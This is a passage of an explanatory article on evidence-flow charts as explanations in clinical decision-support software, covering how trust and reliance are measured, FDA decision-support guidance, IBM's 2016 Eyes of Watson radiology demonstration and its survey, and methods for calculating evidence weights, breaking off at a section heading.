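# Evidence-flow charts as explanations of clinical AI: what they do for clinicians' understanding and trust

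## Evidence-flow charts, trust and reliance: the terms needed

Some software that helps clinicians reach a diagnosis shows its reasoning in an evidence-flow chart. The chart puts the patient's findings on one side and the possible diagnoses on the other, with lines between them that are thicker where a finding counts for more. IBM showed one to radiologists in 2016, in a demonstration system called Eyes of Watson. These charts are meant to show clinicians why the system gave an answer, so that they can better judge when to act on it.

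In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The software has three findings: a raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), pain that sharpens when she breathes in, and a swollen left calf. It ranks pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lungs) first and heart attack second. On the chart, a thick line joins the swollen calf to pulmonary embolism, and a thinner line joins the breathing pain to it. A thick line joins the raised troponin to heart attack, and a thin line joins it to pulmonary embolism, because a large clot can also strain the heart enough to raise troponin.

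The doctor could learn more from this chart than from a ranked list alone. She can see that pulmonary embolism ranks first mostly because of the swollen calf. If she knows that the calf swelled after a knee operation years ago and never went down, she has a reason to discount that line and look again at heart attack. She can also see that no line starts from an electrocardiogram, so the software ranked the diagnoses without one. She cannot tell from the chart whether the answer is right, because a wrong answer also has lines, and they may be just as thick.

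The software here is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to rule-based systems of the late 1950s. Current systems typically run machine-learning models on electronic health records.

An explanation is whatever the interface shows about how the system got from the patient's data to its answer. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and separates explanations of a single patient's result from explanations of how a model behaves across many patients. The chest-pain chart explains a single result. The review also distinguishes explanations from AI confidence, the figure a system attaches to its answer ("pulmonary embolism,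 71%"), which gives no reasons.

An evidence weight is a number for how strongly a finding moves the system towards or away from an answer, and it sets the width of the line on the chart. Designers can calculate it from statistics on how often a finding accompanies a disease, or by working out what each input contributed to a finished model's output. Methods that divide a model's output among its inputs are usually called feature attribution. The best known is SHAP, which uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the credit. SHAP and heat maps over medical images dominate the 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed, so most of what researchers know about clinicians and explanations comes from those formats.

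A Sankey chart, which is older and more general than an evidence-flow chart, shows stages joined by bands whose width is proportional to a quantity. Engineers use it to show energy flows, such as a power station's fuel, drawn as a broad band that splits into one band for electricity and another for waste heat. Evidence-flow charts often look similar, but nothing physically travels from the patient to the diagnosis, and the widths need not add up as units of energy do.

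Charts of this kind seem to be rare in the research on clinical interfaces. Sheng and colleagues identified 12 recurring design patterns in their 43 papers, and none connects findings to competing diagnoses. The closest pattern draws a link from a feature's attribution score to the patient data behind it, such as a series of laboratory values. Two of the 12 health professionals they interviewed cautioned that users might not understand what this link means without an introduction.

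### Clarity, comprehension, trust and reliance

A team that wants to know whether the chart helps the doctor could measure at least four outcomes, and studies often mix them.

One is the clinician's feeling that the chart is clear. This is the easiest to measure, because she only has to rate a statement such as "the explanation was easy to follow" on a scale.

Comprehension is what the clinician can correctly say or predict about the system. Researchers can test it with questions that have right answers, such as which finding counted most towards heart attack, or whether the ranking would change if the troponin were normal. They can then run the system to check her answers. A rating will not capture comprehension, because she might find the chart perfectly clear and still misread it, for instance by taking the thick line from the calf to mean that most people with a swollen calf have a clot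 in the lungs.

Trust is a clinician's stated or felt confidence in the system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, used a seven-point scale. The nine clinicians who worked with the AI first gave an average rating of 5.19.

Reliance is whether the doctor acts on the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour that someone else can observe. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used a protocol with more than one step. Typically, the participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change the decision. The first step matters because agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. If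 the doctor already favoured pulmonary embolism before she saw the chart, her agreement with the software is no sign that she relied on it.

Trust is easier to measure than reliance because it can be assessed with a questionnaire, but Raees and Papangelis give reasons why it can't stand in for reliance. A person may put high trust in a system that agrees with her without assessing its advice, and another may have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway. Some researchers also blur the two terms by calling observed behaviour "demonstrated trust", which counts as reliance here. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so this literature is better on how to measure reliance than on how clinicians behave.

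There are clinical results in which the outcomes come apart, although all of them concern other kinds of explanation than an evidence-flow chart. Gambetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthiesen and colleagues (2021) on software that predicts a dangerous heart rhythm. The explanations, from a feature-attribution method called LIME, raised clinicians' confidence and left their decisions as they were. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions (p = .018) while their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. (Confidence in one's own diagnosis is a fifth thing, strictly speaking. It can rise because the AI agreed.)

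Gombolay and colleagues (2024), whose study is included in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues, gave clinicians several kinds of explanation for neurological cases, including decision trees and probability scores. Clinicians rated the decision trees most explainable, but higher perceived explainability was associated with worse performance. This doesn't establish that feeling well informed made anyone perform worse, but it does make a rating of clarity a poor substitute for a test of decisions. The survey's summary table records whether clinicians' perceptions were positive, neutral or negative, with no study marked negative. It has no column for whether clinicians relied on right or wrong advice.

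### Following right advice and wrong advice

More reliance is good when the advice is right and bad when it is wrong, so how often clinicians follow the system doesn't show whether a chart helps. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To avoid both errors, a clinician has to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

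Calibrated trust, the corresponding term for the attitude, is trust that is higher where the system is more often right. To measure it, researchers have to compare people's trust with the system's actual performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) did this with lay users and an AI for detecting skin cancer, comparing participants' answers to trust questionnaires and their estimates of the AI's accuracy with measures of its real performance. A good match on average is not enough, because a doctor may correctly believe that a system is right four times in five and still not know which of its answers to doubt.

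In an invented example that illustrates the difference, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. One group of clinicians goes through the cases without a chart, and a comparable group goes through them with one.

| | Without a chart | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| All answers followed (of 100) | 91 | 97 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | about 1% |
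| Over-reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers detected | 25% | 10% |

Suppose the second group also reports higher trust on a questionnaire. The chart would then count as a success by both that measure and the agreement rate, which rose from 91% to 97%, even though the clinicians now catch only 2 of the 20 errors instead of 5. Their trust has become less well calibrated: without the chart they followed right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with it the gap is about 9 points.

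Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Assume that clinicians who reject a wrong answer find the right one, and that those who reject a right answer end up wrong. Then 81 decisions are correct both without the chart (76 plus 5) and with it (79 plus 2). If clinicians sometimes replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, accuracy is slightly higher with the chart. So whether this chart does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It prevents three rejections of good advice and adds three acceptances of bad advice. If following the bad advice means sending a patient home with a clot in her lungs, the chart does more harm than good. A chart that worked as its designers hope would reduce the 15 acceptances of wrong answers without also reducing the 76 acceptances of right ones.

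With only 20 wrong answers in each group, as in this example, a difference of three could easily be chance. The typical evaluation in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues was also small, with fewer than 25 clinicians. To measure over-reliance, a trial has to include enough wrong answers, adding them deliberately if necessary.

Some researchers sort real decisions in this way. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of an OpenAI model, one of them set up as an agent that can take several steps on its own. It did not compare using a chart with using none. The researchers took physicians' rankings of reliance, counted only the top rank as "trust" (reliance, in the terms used here), and checked each case against the correct answer. For the agent, they report over-reliance of 23.9% (49 cases) and rejection of correct output of 4.6% (5 cases).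 The counts imply totals of about 205 cases for the first percentage and about 109 for the second, so the percentages have different denominators and can't be compared directly with the invented figures.

The agent did significantly better than the other version when the researchers added the two kinds of error together. But a combined count can stay the same while one kind of error rises and the other falls. In the invented example, there are 19 errors without the chart (15 and 4) and 19 with it (18 and 1).

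### The regulatory reason for showing a basis

In the United States the question also has legal weight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, takes some decision support out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out the four conditions that the software must meet together. It must not process medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And its purpose must be to let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to "rely primarily" on it. The guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, is not legally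 binding, but it shows developers where FDA intends to look. (In August FDA (2026) also put out a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with a call for comments on how to assess and monitor them.)

An evidence-flow chart is relevant to the fourth condition, as one of the guidance's examples shows. The software in that example reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. FDA treats it as a device because clinicians cannot tell which information from the record was used as input, lack details of the data behind the algorithm, and cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation. A chart of weighted findings could largely solve the problem of the key variables and partly solve that of the inputs. It would not supply the missing details about the data, because line widths don't show whose records the developers used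 or how they validated the model.

A chart also would not help software that counts as a device on other grounds. A system that reads the X-ray itself is a device, however clear its explanation. The chest-pain system is very probably a device too. FDA's examples of devices include software that uses reported electrocardiogram changes and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks, partly because the decision is urgent and a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output. But the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer a differential diagnosis (a list of candidate conditions) for a clinician to review, provided the software meets the other conditions.

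The fourth condition reflects a worry about automation bias, which FDA defines as people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. The law's remedy is to let clinicians review the basis for the advice. This works only if they do review it and then follow less of the wrong advice, which an experiment can test. The guidance recommends plain language, warns against information overload and says some developers may need usability testing. A developer could do all of that and still find that clinicians behave like the second group in the example, who had the basis in front of them and followed 18 of the 20 wrong answers.

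## The 2016 radiology demonstration and its survey

IBM showed Eyes of Watson (Watson is its brand name for AI products) at the 2016 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), held in Chicago from 27 November to 2 December. Visitors could watch the system work through a radiology case and then see its reasoning as a Sankey chart. Afterwards, 1,025 of them completed a survey. Kanjaria, Pillai and colleagues (2020), in *Receptivity of an AI Cognitive Assistant by the Radiology Community*, took the answers as evidence of "a very high level of receptiveness" to AI among radiologists. Four of the six authors worked at IBM.

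The organisers advertised the exhibit partly in terms of trust. In its notice to attendees, RSNA (2016) asked whether the machines' thought processes were similar enough to those of radiologists "to be trusted as assistants". In *We got to see how IBM's Watson supercomputer could help diagnose*, a Business Insider reporter's account from the exhibit, Tanveer Syeda-Mahmood, the IBM researcher behind the project, says that the display shows how the system eliminated the other possibilities, "so you can be confident that it's not just magic". The steps were therefore meant to raise trust, but whether the system deserved more trust depends on how often it was right, and Kanjaria and colleagues give no figure for that.

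### From the question to the chart

The system answered multiple-choice questions, each with a short patient history, a set of images and four possible answers. In one example, a 61-year-old woman arrives at the emergency room with a heart murmur and acute chest pain. She has had a heart attack before and has smoked for years. The user looks at her chest X-ray and picks the most likely diagnosis.

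The system handled two kinds of question, those that ask for a diagnosis, like this one, and those that ask what to do next for the patient. It first used a naive Bayes classifier to decide which kind it had been given. This simple statistical method looks at how often each word has appeared in earlier questions of each kind, treats the words as independent of one another, and picks the more likely kind. The team chose it largely for its speed, since the system had to respond while a visitor stood at the screen.

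A second program then extracted the medical concepts from the text, such as age, symptoms and medications, including any that the text ruled out. It added synonyms and related terms, because a question might contain "heart attack" where IBM's knowledge base had "myocardial infarction". The system used this longer list to retrieve what the knowledge base held on every candidate disease. IBM had built the knowledge base from standard medical vocabularies, clinical websites and other texts. Its simplest entries link a finding to a disease, such as chest pain as a sign or symptom of myocardial infarction. Pillai and others on the team also described the design in a 2019 SPIE paper, where they call the question a "semantic query" to the knowledge base.

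The system had a collection of programs for analyzing images, each aimed at a particular disease or abnormality. IBM's press release for the meeting said the demonstration could detect, among other things, tears in the wall of the aorta and clots in the arteries of the lungs. To choose a program, the system compared each program's text description with the possible answers and ranked the closest match first. This helped it distinguish between similar programs, such as the one for a tear in the aorta (a dissection) and the one for a bulge in it (an aneurysm).

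After the first program had analysed the images, a reasoning module combined its results with the evidence from the text and calculated a probability for each of the four answers. If the evidence was too weak to support any of them, the system ran the next program on the list and recalculated, repeating this until the evidence was strong enough to support one. If the system stopped after one program, it could have missed a sign of another disease in the same image, and the chart would have no line for that sign. The task was also easier than a radiologist's in one respect, because the question came with four possible answers that included the right diagnosis, and radiologists aren't given such a list in practice.

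The last screen showed the Sankey chart. Coloured lines ran from the data points to the possible answers, with different colours for different categories and for the transitions between stages. The top-ranked answer had the most lines and the thickest. Users could hover over a line to see how much weight the system had given its data point and which answers that point was connected to.

Kanjaria and colleagues write that a line's thickness stood for the weight of the data point "and its underlying confidence", but a single width can't show those two quantities separately. Suppose a thin line runs from "tear in the aortic wall" to aortic dissection. The image program may have detected a tear with low confidence, though a real tear would be very strong evidence. Or it may have detected one with high confidence, and the system gave the finding little weight. The chart would look the same in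 both cases. In the first, the radiologist should check the image for the tear herself. In the second, she has no reason to doubt the detection and should ask why it counts for so little. Hovering over the line would help only if the number on the screen distinguished weight from confidence, and Kanjaria and colleagues mention just one weight. They also give no formula for combining it with the confidence, and there are several ways to calculate such weights.

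The chart is also described in terms of supporting evidence, which fits awkwardly with Syeda-Mahmood's remark about eliminating possibilities. Radiologists often reject a diagnosis because a finding counts against it. If the chart showed only support, they would see only that the rejected diagnosis had fewer or thinner lines.

Syeda-Mahmood also told Business Insider that the demonstration showed a simplified version of the process running behind the scenes, to make it easier to understand. A visitor could therefore have read the chart correctly and still had an incomplete idea of how the system reached its answer. That may be reasonable for a five-minute demonstration, but it would need more justification in a hospital, where a doctor might use the chart to decide whether to believe the answer.

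### At the kiosks

Visitors to the exhibit could watch two training videos, each two and a half minutes long, and then use one of 16 kiosks. Each kiosk offered four cases, drawn at random from about 200 that radiologists working with IBM's engineers had prepared on breast imaging and on the heart and blood vessels. Users could choose an answer before pressing "Ask Watson", or press it straight away. The system ran slowly by design, so that users could follow it as it picked out the clinical information, marked the normal anatomy, searched for disease and updated the probability of each answer. The chart appeared at the end, and users could then go back to any step.

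RSNA (2017) counted 54,037 people registered for the meeting, about half of them professionals. The exhibit drew 2,927 visitors, or about 5% of those registered. Of these visitors, 1,991 signed in at a kiosk and went through a total of 7,023 questions, about three and a half each.

| | Asked the system | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an answer | 4,235 | 70 |
| Chose no answer | 2,129 | 589 |

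Users pressed the button to ask the system on 6,364 of the 7,023 questions, or about 91%. Kanjaria and colleagues conclude that around 91% of users were interested in seeing how the system worked, but the figure is a share of questions, so someone who pressed the button four times is counted four times. Pressing the button is also weak evidence of interest in explanations, because it was the only way to see the system do anything and it also revealed the answer. There is no count of how many users hovered over a line.

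Users averaged 43 seconds a question. If that covers everything from the patient's history to the last screen, they spent at most a few seconds on the chart. If it covers only the time they took to answer, there is no figure for how long they looked at the chart.

The users' own answers were mostly wrong. Each person got fewer than one question right on average, and people answered 4,305 questions in all, so fewer than 46% of the answers were correct. The true share was probably much lower. Wrong answers took 41 seconds on average, right answers took 51, and the overall average was 43. If all three averages cover the same questions, roughly one answer in five was right, which is about what guessing among four options would achieve.

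Many users told staff at the exhibit that they had picked a wrong answer on purpose, to test the system. Kanjaria and colleagues find some support for this in the response times, since 51% of users answered in under 30 seconds, which they consider too little time to reach the right conclusion. Another possible explanation is that many users didn't know the answer. Business Insider's reporter, who had no training in radiology, was shown an image of a breast and guessed. Only 45% of the 1,991 users were radiologists, and fewer than 100 specialised in chest or breast imaging, the areas the demonstration covered.

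This makes some of the early publicity misleading. In her March 2017 magazine article *A Meeting of the Minds*, Nunn wrote that Eyes of Watson had attracted 2,000 "radiologist viewers", but the number was about 900 (45% of 1,991). She also relayed Syeda-Mahmood's report that radiologists gave "uniform feedback" that the tools would be excellent for teaching. Business Insider also heard that some people might use the system to train new radiologists, but found reactions otherwise mixed, with some doctors excited and others sceptical.

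The kiosks came close to the usual protocol for measuring reliance, since users answered before asking the system in 4,235 cases. But Kanjaria and colleagues report no second answers, so we cannot tell whether users changed their minds, or whether they did so when the system was right. Users could evaluate the system's diagnosis at the end of each case, but the published results do not include those evaluations, if IBM kept them. Any first answers that users got wrong for fun would also have been a poor baseline.

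### What the survey asked

The survey had seven questions. In the first four, respondents rated on five-point scales how helpful the system had been in their decision-making, how impressed they were with the demonstration, how likely they were to use the system as an assistant, and how likely it was to improve their workflow. The fifth was whether they or their institution would like to learn more about using the system for teaching. In the sixth, they ticked what would motivate them to use the system. The last was an open question about where it belonged in their workflow, with room for other comments.

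None of the seven survey questions is about the chart. None tests comprehension, covers whether the explanation was clear, or measures how far the respondent trusted a particular answer. The first question, on help with decision-making, comes closest. But it is hard to know what respondents had in mind when they answered it, because in most cases they had either chosen an answer before the system offered any help or chosen none at all.

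The best-known result is that nearly 85% of respondents were impressed. Kanjaria and colleagues got this figure by adding up the "slightly", "somewhat" and "very" impressed answers. On the form, though, "slightly impressed" came second from the bottom, below "neutral". Some respondents will have chosen it as mild praise, but others may have gone by its position and meant that they were less than neutral. The 85% includes both groups. The scale for helpfulness had the same flaw.

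Only about half of the kiosk users took the survey, and the other 966 may have thought differently. The 85% share represents about 870 of the 1,025 respondents. If everyone who skipped the survey was unimpressed, the share among all kiosk users would be 44%, and if they were all impressed, it would be 92%. The true share is presumably somewhere between, but people who enjoy a demonstration are probably more willing to stay and answer questions about it. Visitors had also chosen to come to an AI exhibit, a problem that Kanjaria and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had no data on what visitors thought beforehand, so they could not say whether the exhibit had changed anyone's impression.

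A majority said they would like to use such a tool in future, while 15% did not believe it would improve their workflow. Respondents were judging the whole demonstration, including the image analysis, the changing probabilities, the final answer and the novelty of putting a question to Watson. No comparison group saw the same demonstration without the chart, so the survey can't show how much the chart affected their opinions. It does show that several hundred people at a radiology conference were open to an AI assistant in 2016, when many in the profession were worried about being replaced by one.

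### What would persuade them to use it

The answers to the sixth question are more informative because they concern the evidence people wanted before using the system. Most respondents said they would use it if they or a peer had personally reviewed its performance, or if the results had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Approval by a government body or their own organisation was less persuasive.

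So these respondents wanted to know how well the system performed, preferably from someone they trusted or from their own experience. They couldn't learn that from a chart that explains a single case. But the survey doesn't show that they cared more about performance than about explanations. Apart from "other", the form offered only those four options, which were all some kind of review or endorsement, and none was about seeing why the system gave each answer.

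Respondents could have mentioned the chart in their answers to the open question. Kanjaria and colleagues print a sample of the replies, chosen to show the most popular feedback, and none mentions it. Most are about when the AI should give its input. One respondent wanted the system to review findings after the radiologist had written the report but before she signed it. Another wanted it to run before the radiologist looked at the images. A third thought it could help on night shifts or in small hospitals, where there may be no colleague to ask about a difficult case.

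The respondent who wrote the longest reply preferred AI as a second reader, with the radiologist reading first and then using the AI to check for anything missed. The respondent believed that a radiologist whose only job was to look for the machine's mistakes would become demoralised and would more easily ignore its suggestions. This is a worry about under-reliance that depends on who reads first, which no chart would change. It is one person's prediction, and researchers have since interviewed clinicians about such matters more systematically.

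IBM had reasons to run the exhibit other than research on explanations. *Medical Imaging, Powered by IBM* (Thibault, 2016) quotes Syeda-Mahmood as saying that the company designed it to show physicians that they would soon be able to "navigate an abundance of digital data". *IBM Watson finding its way into real-world image interpretation* (MedCity News, 2016) reported that, as a follow-up, RSNA would include Eyes of Watson in its Case of the Day emails and IBM would study whether Watson agreed with radiologists. That study could have supplied some of the missing information about the system's performance, but not about how the chart affected the people who saw it.

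To measure the chart's effect on clinicians, IBM could have removed it from eight of the 16 kiosks and randomly assigned visitors to kiosks with or without it. IBM would also have needed to record visitors' second answers, include enough cases that the system got wrong, and count radiologists separately from other visitors.

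## How evidence weights are calculated and drawn as flows

Kanjaria and colleagues published no formula for the line widths in Eyes of Watson, so readers can't recalculate the chart. Other researchers did publish formulas for similar displays, some of them decades earlier. These formulas differ more than a reader would guess from the finished drawings. For the same findings and final probability, one method produces a thick line where another produces almost no line.

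### Adding up the evidence

Most of the methods build on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the diagnosis is true than if it is false. For example, an invented patient with a suspected pulmonary embolism comes from a group in which 10% turn out to have one. Her calf is swollen, which is true of 30% of patients with an embolism and 5% of those without, so the ratio is 6. Her calf is also tender, which is true of 30% of patients with an embolism and 10% of those without, so the ratio is 3. Her pulse is normal, which is true of 40% of patients with an embolism and 80% of those without, so the ratio is 0.5 and the finding counts against the diagnosis.

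Each ratio multiplies the odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 1/9 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 1. Odds of 1 mean the probability of an embolism is now 50%.

Products are hard to draw, because a viewer who sees three lines running into one box will naturally add their widths. Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum. The statistician I. J. Good worked with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and called it the weight of evidence. Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, a dissertation that reviews the older ways of explaining probabilistic systems, multiplies the logarithm by 100, which gives a unit called the centiban. Multiplying by 10 gives decibans, which are easier to read:

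W(D : E) = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(E | D) / P(E | not D) ]

Here D is the diagnosis, E is the finding, and P(E | D) is the probability of the finding among patients who have the diagnosis. A ratio of 10 is worth 10 decibans, a ratio of 1 is worth nothing, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight. If the findings are independent, their weights simply add to the log odds that the doctor started with:

log odds after = log odds before + W(D : E₁) + W(D : E₂) + W(D : E₃)

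For this patient the sum is −9.5 + 7.8 + 4.8 − 3.0 = 0 (the figures are rounded), and log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%. The chart would have lines 7.8 and 4.8 units wide for embolism and one 3.0 units wide against it. The −9.5, the largest term in magnitude, does not come from any finding.

Two findings, such as a swollen calf and a tender one, are "independent" here if knowing one does not change the probability of the other, both among patients with an embolism and among those without one. A naive Bayes classifier assumes this of every pair of findings. It reaches its answer by adding weights of this kind (or, equivalently, by multiplying the ratios), so a chart of the weights shows the calculation itself. Šutovský mentions ExplainD, a 2006 program that draws the evidence for such models.

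A weight also depends on what the designer compares the diagnosis with. PATHFINDER, an early system for diagnosing lymph-node disease, calculated how far a finding favoured one disease over another and drew the result as a bar graph. NESTOR, from 1984, let the user compare a diagnosis with one other or with all its alternatives. The choice of comparison can change a weight from positive to negative. A raised troponin counts in favour of pulmonary embolism if the alternative is a strained chest muscle, but against it if the alternative is a heart attack. On a chart with several candidate diagnoses, viewers need to know which comparison a line represents to interpret it properly.

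### When two findings overlap

Swelling and tenderness in the calf often come from the same clot or injury, so they are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that among patients with a swollen calf, the calf is also tender in 60% of those with an embolism and 50% of those without. Once the doctor knows about the swelling, the tenderness has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 3. The odds are then 1/9 × 6 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability is about 29%. A program that assumed independence would still report 50%.

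The two calf findings together now have a ratio of 7.2, or 8.6 decibans. The total is the same whichever finding the doctor enters first, but the order changes how it is divided between them. If she enters the swelling first, it contributes its full 7.8 decibans and the tenderness adds 0.8. If she enters the tenderness first, it contributes 4.8 and the swelling adds 3.8. Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997), in *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, calculated each weight given the findings already entered. On a ward, the order might simply be the order in which results came back from the laboratory, so two patients with identical findings and probabilities could have different charts.

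The Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, removes the effect of order by averaging each finding's weight over all possible orders. Only two orders matter here, and the averages are 5.8 decibans for the swelling and 2.8 for the tenderness. This gives a third chart for the same answer. The table adds two more methods, with all figures in decibans.

| Method | Swollen calf | Tender calf | Normal pulse | Sum |
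|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling entered before tenderness | 7.8 | 0.8 | −3.0 | 5.6 |
| Tenderness entered before swelling | 3.8 | 4.8 | −3.0 | 5.6 |
| Shapley average | 5.8 | 2.8 | −3.0 | 5.6 |
| Each finding on its own | 7.8 | 4.8 | −3.0 | 9.5 |
| Each finding removed in turn | 3.8 | 0.8 | −3.0 | 1.6 |

The three findings have a true combined effect of 5.6 decibans, but the last two methods give different totals. The calf findings share about 4 decibans of evidence. Measuring each finding on its own counts the shared part twice, and removing each in turn leaves it out, because the other calf finding still supplies it. The Shapley average gives half of it to each. The results differ because the methods measure different things, such as how much a result added when it arrived or how much would change if we had never had it, not because of mistakes in arithmetic. A doctor looking at a line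 3.8 units wide can't know which of these it shows unless the interface labels it.

SHAP applies this averaging to the output of any kind of finished model, which makes the calculation harder. Twenty findings can be put in more than two quintillion orders, so the software needs shortcuts or samples. If a model can't run without a value for the pulse, the software usually leaves the pulse out by substituting values from other patients. The designer's choice of those patients therefore affects the widths of the flows.

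The relative widths of the lines also depend on the scale. Calculated on probabilities instead of log odds, the Shapley values for the same patient are 21.3 percentage points for the swelling, 8.4 for the tenderness and −11.2 for the pulse. Together they raise the probability from 10% to about 29%. The tenderness and pulse lines were almost equally wide in decibans (2.8 and 3.0), but in percentage points the pulse line is clearly wider.

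### Taking a finding away

INSITE, which Henri Suermondt described in his 1992 doctoral thesis, measures a finding by removal. The program calculates the probability of each possible answer with all the findings, takes one finding out, recalculates, and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. INSITE's measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, kept the procedure but replaced the measure with the Hellinger distance. If p stands for the probabilities with all the findings and q for those with one removed, the two measures are:

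KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

Hellinger distance = √[ Σ (√p − √q)² ] / √2

Kyrimi and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Hellinger distance for practical reasons. The KL divergence fails when calculating it requires dividing by zero, which can happen when a finding completely rules out a diagnosis. The Hellinger distance always lies between 0 and 1 and also works for continuous quantities, such as predicted blood loss. It treats a move from 90% to 91% as larger than one from 50% to 51%, which the team considered appropriate because probabilities near 0 or 1 represent near certainty.

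For the patient with the overlapping calf findings, removing the swelling lowers the probability of embolism from 29% to 14%, removing the tenderness lowers it to 25%, and removing the normal pulse raises it to 44%. The pulse has the largest effect in percentage points, but the swelling has the largest effect by Hellinger distance (0.125, against 0.117 for the pulse and 0.029 for the tenderness). KL divergence ranks the findings in the same order as Hellinger distance but exaggerates the gaps. If line widths were proportional to KL divergence, the line for the swelling would be about 20 times as wide as the one for the tenderness, compared with about four times under Hellinger distance.

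Neither distance has a sign, so the software must work out the direction separately. Both methods compare the change from removing one finding with the change from removing all of them. A finding is supportive if the two changes are in the same direction and conflicting if they are in opposite directions. This can produce odd labels. In one example from Kyrimi and colleagues, a trauma patient has an 11% risk of coagulopathy (a failure of the blood to clot), which is only 14% higher in relative terms than the average trauma patient's. The explanation still labels three findings "very important". Strong findings for and against had almost cancelled out, so removing a single supporting finding changed the risk more than removing all the findings.

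Removal has a worse weakness when findings are redundant. If a patient has two positive tests and either is enough to prove the diagnosis, removing one doesn't change the probability. Each test therefore scores zero, and the chart shows no line from either, even though they are the only two findings that matter. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the reverse one, in which an outcome needs two conditions and one is absent, but they accepted the risk in exchange for speed.

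The thorough solution is to remove findings in every possible combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional finding and passes a million at 20. INSITE first estimates how long this would take. If the estimate is too long, it removes findings one at a time, then removes those it classified as unimportant together to check whether they matter as a group. For the two tests, this check would fail, and INSITE would report that its selection was unreliable. BANTER, a tutoring program for medical students, avoids the problem by measuring each finding on its own against the starting probability, but it then counts overlapping evidence twice, as the table showed.

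The designer also has to decide which findings get a line. In INSITE, the user chooses how much change in the probability is too small to matter. Since a doctor in an emergency department has no time for that, Kyrimi and colleagues automated the step. Their program starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until at least half of the findings pass. This keeps the list short, but it ties the number of lines to the number of findings instead of to their strength. In their numerical example, six findings together raise a probability from 9.7% to 20%. Three pass the threshold, two of which count against the diagnosis. The program leaves out a finding whose removal would lower the probability from 20% to 15%, almost half of the total rise.

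### Choosing the steps in between

So far, every line has run straight from a finding to a diagnosis. Many systems also have intermediate steps, which usually come from a Bayesian network. This is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, which a program uses to calculate the probability of a diagnosis. In the embolism example, the network might place "clot in a leg vein" between the swollen calf and the clot in the lungs. A real network can have dozens of intermediate variables and many routes through them, far too many to show on one chart.

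INSITE cuts the routes down in stages, starting with the test that takes the least computation. It first uses the shape of the graph to discard every variable that can't carry information from the findings to the diagnosis. It then lists the chains that connect each important finding to the diagnosis, and compares the probability of every variable along a chain before and after the findings came in. If the probability of any variable has hardly changed, INSITE drops the whole chain, because that variable blocks it. Finally, it deletes individual links and recalculates the probability of the diagnosis given the findings, leaving a link out if that probability barely changes. Šutovský notes that the result of this last test is difficult to interpret when deleting a link also changes the probability of the diagnosis before any findings.

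The blocking rule has one exception. If a patient is sneezing and the cause could be either a cold or an allergy, evidence of an allergy makes a cold less likely. This information passes through the sneezing even though the probability of sneezing can't change, since the doctor has already observed it. INSITE therefore exempts such shared effects from the test.

Other programs use simpler rules. BANTER gives a chain the strength of its weakest variable, keeps the strongest chains, and prefers the shorter when two are equal. Kyrimi and colleagues consider only the diagnosis's direct causes in the graph, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. From these they keep the unobserved variables that lie on an open route from an important finding. In their coagulopathy network, this reduced 11 candidates to two, the severity of the tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues.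 The rule is fast, but the team notes that it can miss important steps further back in a large network.

Shortening a chain can also change the explanation. Šutovský reports that Chajewska and Draper objected to INSITE because different mechanisms can produce the same final probability. A program that checks only the final probability might keep a set of findings that leads to 50% through a heart problem, when the full set led there through a leg clot. Their remedy was to check that the intermediate probabilities hold too. This takes more computing in networks with many crossing routes, and they did not test the resulting explanations on users.

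### Four designs

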